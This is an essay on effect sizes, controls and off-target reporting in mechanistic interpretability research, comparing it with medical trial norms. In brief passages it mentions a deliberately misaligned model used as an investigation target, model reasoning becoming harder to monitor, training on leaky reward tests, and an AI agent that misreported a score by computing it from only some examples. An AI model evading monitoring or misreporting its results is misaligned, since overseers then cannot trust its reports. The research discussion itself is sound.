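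In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the descriptions. AI agents that used the descriptions beat baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. But the training rewarded accurate reconstruction and didn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the agents' success doesn't show that any given description is true. The researchers used other methods to check their case studies.

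Nanda and colleagues reply that a proxy task can test understanding. For example, a researcher might predict what an intervention will do and check whether she is right. This answers the objection, but she then faces the same problems of judging an intervention's effect. Joshi and colleagues accept proxy tasks as a useful complement to causal inference, but they think causal inference is needed to specify when success on one task should carry over to another.

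*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the approach, warns that the more researchers optimise for a proxy task, the more likely it is to drift from the real goal. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that scores well by catching only explicit admissions. They recommend regularly looking for ways the task could diverge from the goal.

Another objection is that a discovery may only become useful much later. One commenter on their post doubts that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Nanda and colleagues agree that undirected research may produce more important breakthroughs and want some researchers to keep doing it. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the discovery of induction heads with helping researchers design better state space models, an alternative to transformers.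 Failing to beat a baseline now is therefore weak evidence that an explanation will never be useful.

Some researchers also think that the DeepMind team gave up on fuller explanations too soon. Nanda and colleagues think networks have some clear structure and a long tail of messy rules, and they are willing to leave the messy rules unexplained. Cammarata is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the neuron responses examined had one main job. But a neuron whose job is easy to describe may still have a negligible effect on the behaviour in question, so researchers still need a minimum effect size.

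*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) also describes a shift at Anthropic from fully explaining networks towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If written reasoning does become less informative, a method that adds nothing to reading it today could become essential.

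Lindsey also cites the need to investigate incidents, including cyber exploits directed at real systems. Investigators want to know why a model did something on a particular occasion, which an average effect over thousands of prompts can't explain. They need to know whether changing a component would have changed what the model did that time, and it might have, even if the component's average effect is small.

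## What interpretability papers report, compared with psychology and medicine

Interpretability researchers usually publish the size of the effects they find. They seldom decide in advance how large an effect would have to be to matter, and they often don't measure how the same intervention affects other behaviour. Medical researchers normally do both, because they have to justify a trial's sample size and watch for side effects.

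### Nine papers compared

The table below compares nine papers on ablation, patching or steering. Two are well-known early studies from 2022, and the other seven date from 2025 and 2026. Earlier sections took numbers from all nine, so this is a convenience sample. The counts apply only to these papers, which probably report numbers more fully than the field as a whole, because papers with few numbers were less useful for those sections.

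The third column records whether a paper gives its effect in the original units, along with a score to compare it to. A dash means that an item was not coded, though the paper may still include it.

| Paper | Method | Raw effect with reference | Interval | Control | Off-target effects | Smallest effect fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2022 | Ablation | Yes | No | Random components | No | No |
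| Meng and colleagues, 2022 | Patching | Yes | Yes | Other tokens and layers | For edits only | No |
| Wu and colleagues (*AxBench*), 2025 | Steering | Yes | – | Prompting | Relevance and fluency | No |
| *Size-Matched Nulls*, 2026 | Ablation | Yes | Yes | Shuffled and sign-flipped nulls | Not applicable | Yes, after a pilot |
| Gong and colleagues, 2026 | Ablation | Yes | For some results | Matched sets of heads | – | – |
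| Kadu and colleagues, 2026 | Patching | Yes | Percentiles instead | Early heads, inconclusive | No | Yes, for the replication |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues, 2026 | Ablation | Yes | Yes | Random connections | Other word frequencies | Smallest detectable effect instead |
| Gao and colleagues, 2026 | Steering | Yes | Yes | Random directions | Pull towards answer letters | – |
| Yang and colleagues, 2026 | Steering | Yes | – | Randomly split texts | Eleven measures | – |

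For Wang and colleagues' name-completion circuit, the entries on intervals, controls and off-target effects are based on *Case Study*, the Mechanistic Validity project's page assessing that circuit. *Size-Matched Nulls* tested no separate off-target behaviour because it measured accuracy on every kind of image in the test set.

These researchers did consider magnitude. All nine papers give raw effects with something to compare them to, at least five give an interval for some result, and seven use a random or matched control.

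The gaps are mostly in the last two columns. Five papers measured off-target effects, but only Yang and colleagues measured a broad range of them. They describe similar gaps in steering benchmarks. *AxBench* checks relevance and fluency, another benchmark covers more kinds of behaviour, and a third covers 32 languages, but each leaves out much of what the others measure.

Only two papers clearly set a smallest effect of interest before their main test, and in both cases the researchers had already seen related data. *Size-Matched Nulls* included a pilot, and Kadu and colleagues had run an exploratory analysis.

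*SteerCheck* (2026) compares steering directions with controls built the same way but with randomly flipped signs. The paper set its margins for these comparisons in advance, and three of the four met them.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) has the clearest example of a threshold fixed in advance, though it is not about model internals. The researchers trained small language models using automatic tests that sometimes accepted wrong answers. To test whether this had made the models worse at 292 other tasks, they chose a margin of 1.5 percentage points before collecting even pilot data. The results ruled out a loss that large. The researchers describe this as an upper limit on the harm and don't conclude that there was none.

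Another useful habit from medical research is reporting both sensitivity (the share of true cases caught) and specificity (the share of other cases correctly left alone). *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), which tests whether interventions inside language models can correct their mistakes in medical triage, reports both for every intervention, each with a 95% interval. Sensitivity alone can be misleading, because an intervention that makes a model flag every patient has perfect sensitivity but zero specificity.

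### What the audits counted

Researchers have audited interpretability papers before, but they mostly counted other things. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined the assumptions behind causal claims in ten papers, including the one by Wang and colleagues. One such assumption is that a patch doesn't work through a normally dormant pathway. They coded how causal each abstract's claim was, whether the paper stated its assumptions, and whether the researchers had tested any of them. They also coded whether the paper offered a measure such as faithfulness or an ablation effect as causal support without stating the assumptions behind it.

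None of the ten papers had a section on its assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five offered a measure in place of assumptions, and three more did so with caveats. The other two, both mainly about how interpretability methods fail, treated the measure and the assumptions separately.

Lin and Liu did not code papers for the size of an effect, its uncertainty interval, its controls or its off-target effects, so a paper could report an effect size perfectly and still do badly in their audit. The omission is reasonable given their aim, because even a precisely measured effect can come from a mechanism other than the one claimed.

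Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and only one person coded them, so they don't present the counts as estimates for the field. In a follow-up, two people coded 30 papers from their abstracts and basic details. Neither coder found a section on assumptions, but an abstract would rarely reveal one. Of the 30 papers, 19 or 26 offered a measure in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements.

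*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) includes a pilot audit that compared the wording of claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. For example, saying that a model "encodes" a concept goes too far if the researchers showed only that they could read the concept from its activations. Of 185 claims, 53.5% went further than the method allows (interval 44% to 63%). The figure falls to 47% if some conventional phrases don't count against a paper.

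A language model did the main coding, other models repeated it, and people checked 43 of the claims against the original papers. The audit is a good example of reporting a number with its interval and showing how much it depends on a coding decision. But the coding covered only the kind of causal claim, not its strength, so "this head slightly affects the answer" and "this head largely determines the answer" could receive the same code.

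Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, came closer, because their checklist has separate items for effect size and statistical significance. They built an AI system that reads a project's report, runs its code and marks each item pass or fail. They applied it to 30 interpretability projects, ten by human researchers and 20 by AI agents. The human projects passed the significance item 60% of the time, and the agents' projects never did. If that means six passes out of ten, the 95% interval is about 31% to 83%, so the 60% figure is very uncertain. A pass-or-fail item also can't show which parts of an effect-size report are missing.

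Conference rules have a similar gap. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) includes the checklist required by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The checklist's question about statistics asks for error bars or other information about significance. Researchers can truthfully answer yes without having considered how large an effect must be to matter.

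In their survey of causal methods, Mueller and colleagues describe current practice without counting papers. Researchers commonly measure how faithful a circuit is, and increasingly measure how small it is. They less often test whether an explanation holds for new kinds of input, and they seldom discuss or measure selectivity, which is whether the explanation covers only the behaviour in question. According to the survey, researchers assume that a small, faithful circuit will also be selective, but nobody has properly verified this.

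The complaint of neglect is therefore fair for off-target effects and for thresholds fixed in advance, but harder to judge for intervals. Most papers in the table give intervals for some result, but Asiaee regards a single estimate as the usual practice, and the sample favours papers with detailed statistics. Méloux and colleagues argue that readers shouldn't trust an interpretability claim without a measure of uncertainty, just as they wouldn't trust a clinical trial that gave an effect size without an interval.

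### The measures in the November 2026 survey

Barez and colleagues propose measures for five aspects of an explanation: how accurately it attributes the behaviour to components, how complete and how stable it is, whether its causal claims hold, and whether people can use it. One measure is for methods that estimate a component's effect without intervening on it, for example from gradients. If a is the estimated effect on an input and s is the measured effect, then

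effect-size error = average of |a − s|.

The effect-size error can reveal mistakes that a correlation would miss. Suppose the estimates for three prompts are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 logits, and the measured effects are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The correlation is 1, although every estimate is twice the measured effect. The effect-size error is 0.2 logits, equal to the average measured effect.

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a real error of this kind. In a model from the OLMo family, a simple calculation of how much each attention head contributes to a direction overstated the contributions about threefold because it ignored a normalisation step. Reblitz-Richardson caught the error by comparing the calculated contributions with what the heads actually wrote to the residual stream. The check has to look for totals that are too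 large as well as too small.

Three of the survey's other measures concern causal claims:

- necessity = 1 − (score with the components ablated / normal score)
- sufficiency = score with everything else ablated / normal score
- specificity = effect on the target behaviour / total effect on the target and control behaviours, ignoring signs.

Barez and colleagues recommend comparing a set of components' necessity and sufficiency with those of random sets of the same size. By their formula, the three main Name Mover heads that Gong and colleagues ablated have a necessity of 11%.

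The specificity score depends on how many control tasks the researcher includes. In the invented example from the previous section, ablating the name circuit lowered accuracy by 60 points on names and 5 on dates, so its specificity is 60/65, or 92%. If the researcher had tested ten control tasks and accuracy had fallen by 5 points on each, the score would be 60/110, or 55%, although the circuit would be no less specific. Listing the effect on each task avoids this problem.

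To measure coverage, the share of inputs with a meaningful effect, researchers must choose the smallest effect that counts as meaningful. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds in their framework may have no theoretical basis and will need calibration. But they ask researchers to define success before applying a method and to report all five aspects, even when some results are unfavourable.

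### Size as a condition for promotion

The Mechanistic Validity project gives effect size a more formal role. It grades claims as proposed, causally suggestive, mechanistically supported, triangulated or validated. A causally suggestive claim needs evidence that its components are necessary. A mechanistically supported claim also needs an effect large enough to make sense of the proposed computation. The higher grades require evidence such as selectivity and robustness to new prompts.

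Under the project's standards, a paper on a circuit should report the circuit's score, the full model's score, the ratio between them and the type of ablation. A large effect doesn't guarantee promotion. In *Case Study*, the name-completion circuit has a large effect but is still only causally suggestive, partly because Wang and colleagues didn't test whether removing the circuit damages other tasks, and partly because their 87% has no uncertainty interval.

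The same page first correctly describes that 87% as a sufficiency score, but later misreports it as the drop in the logit difference when the circuit is ablated, which would be a necessity score. The full model's logit difference is 3.56, so the circuit alone produces about 3.1. An 87% drop would mean that the rest of the model produces only about 0.46, which may or may not be true, but the sufficiency score is not evidence for it.

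Two other figures on the page look doubtful. It puts the loss from ablating a single Name Mover head at about 1.2 logits, but Gong and colleagues measured a loss of only 0.28 when they ablated all three main ones. Different prompts or ablations could explain part of this gap. The page also cites Miller and colleagues as finding that the circuit's faithfulness fell below 50%, but the largest change they found in its average score was a rise to nearly 150%. Elsewhere the project lists their paper under another paper's title. The criteria may still be sensible, but anyone quoting the project's assessments should check the numbers in the original papers.

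### Guidelines for trials with people

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers experiments that compare people given access to an AI system with people without it. Its 33 guidelines closely follow medical practice. Under them, researchers should report each effect both in its original units and as a standardised effect, with a 95% interval and an exact p-value. They should also decide before the analysis how large an effect would matter in practice, and use Cohen's labels only if they can justify them for the field. For new causal claims, the threshold is p < 0.005 instead of the usual p < 0.05.

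These guidelines differ from the two interpretability proposals mainly in how they handle thresholds. Barez and colleagues leave the minimum effect to the researcher, and the Mechanistic Validity project supplies general figures, such as 10% of the behaviour for a single component. The project's figures are judgements, like the 0.8 overlap that *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* suggests for calling a circuit stable. The trial guidelines also let researchers choose the number, but require them to do so before the analysis. This seems the best rule to borrow because, although a threshold chosen in advance may still be arbitrary, nobody can adjust it to fit the result. According to the guidelines, nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

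### Which norms transfer

Interpretability researchers should be able to meet a higher standard of reproducibility than medical researchers, because they can rerun an experiment on the same network with the same inputs. A published effect size should therefore be reproducible almost exactly, and when it isn't, something is missing from the report. In one project that Bai and colleagues checked, an AI agent had reported a score of 0.66 for the correlation between a circuit's logits and the model's, but the replication gave 0.72. The agent had calculated its figure from only some of the examples.

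Rounding errors depend on how the computer groups its calculations, and they matter when effects are tiny. Kadu and colleagues measured these errors by repeating their replication in reverse order, with 7 inputs at a time instead of 16. All 281 results for the heads they were studying were more than ten times the rounding error, compared with only 111 of the 268 results for control heads. A paper that reports effects of a few ten-thousandths of a logit needs a check like this, which has no real equivalent in a drug trial.

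A stricter p-value threshold is of little use when researchers can add prompts with almost no effort. Even the attention head from the first section, whose effect is negligible, would easily pass the 0.005 threshold. Planning the number of prompts is less important for the same reason.

But trained models are still scarce. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* repeated each kind of training only five times. It compared the runs in pairs, using a test based on every way of reversing the signs of the five differences. There are 2⁵ = 32 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/32, or about 0.031, however many tasks each model attempts. Similarly, adding prompts to an interpretability study of one network can't make it a study of networks in general, because its interval covers other prompts of the same kind but not other models.

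The rules for reporting negative results in psychology and medicine also suit interpretability. A researcher who finds no effect should state the smallest effect the experiment could have detected, and show that the method works where an effect is known to exist. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether certain directions in a model lay within a set of directions related to morality. At one token position, directions that did concern morality scored only 0.40 to 0.47, below the 0.557 threshold for the top 5% of random directions, so a low score there couldn't show that a direction lay outside the set.

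The minimal important difference is the hardest norm to transfer, because nobody experiences a change of 0.3 logits. The people who use an explanation may be the nearest substitute for patients. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring how much better people predict a model's behaviour, and how much more often they fix its errors, when they have the explanation. Developers could then say how much improvement would justify the effort. These studies are slow and expensive, though, and an explanation that helps an interpretability researcher may mean nothing to a doctor. In most experiments, researchers will have to choose the threshold themselves and defend it in terms readers can judge, such as the share of answers that would change.

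### An invented ablation report

The trial guidelines recommend stating a result in one sentence that names the population, the intervention, the effect with its interval, the comparison and the limits of the claim. Reporting an ablation takes a little more space. The following example is invented, including the model.

Ablating head 3 in layer 14 of a 24-layer language model makes the model worse at choosing between "is" and "are". On 4,000 sentence openings such as "The keys to the cabinet", the ablation lowered the average logit difference between the right and wrong verb from 2.10 to 1.38, a fall of 0.72 (95% interval 0.55 to 0.89). The model preferred the right verb on 82% of the sentences, down from 94%. The researchers chose this head from 384 candidates using a separate set of sentences. They replaced its output with its average over 2,000 other sentences, half with singular subjects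 and half with plural ones, and let later layers respond normally. A matched null, which added the same numbers in a random order with ten shuffles per sentence, lowered the logit difference by 0.12 (0.06 to 0.18). The real ablation did 0.60 more damage than the null (0.45 to 0.75). Before the test, the researchers had registered their analysis and set 0.40 logits beyond the null as the smallest effect worth explaining. From a starting difference of 2, a fall of 0.40 lowers the probability of the right verb by about five percentage points. The average fall ranged from 0.41 to 1.00 across the eight sentence templates, and the intervals for the logit differences treat each template as one observation because its sentences are so alike. Across individual sentences, the change had a standard deviation of 0.90, so d_z is 0.80. The logit difference fell by at least 0.40 on 64% of sentences and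 rose on 21%. On a million tokens of ordinary text, the ablation raised the loss from 2.850 to 2.853, and the interval for the rise, 0.002 to 0.004, is well within the registered margin of 0.01. When the model had to choose between "it" and "they", the ablation lowered the logit difference from 1.90 to 1.59, a fall of 0.31 (0.15 to 0.47). That interval includes the registered margin of 0.20, so the researchers can't say whether this off-target effect is large enough to matter. The head contributes to the choice of verb in this model, in sentences like these. The experiment doesn't show whether the head carries the number of the subject, which would take a patching test, and the researchers have not tested other models.
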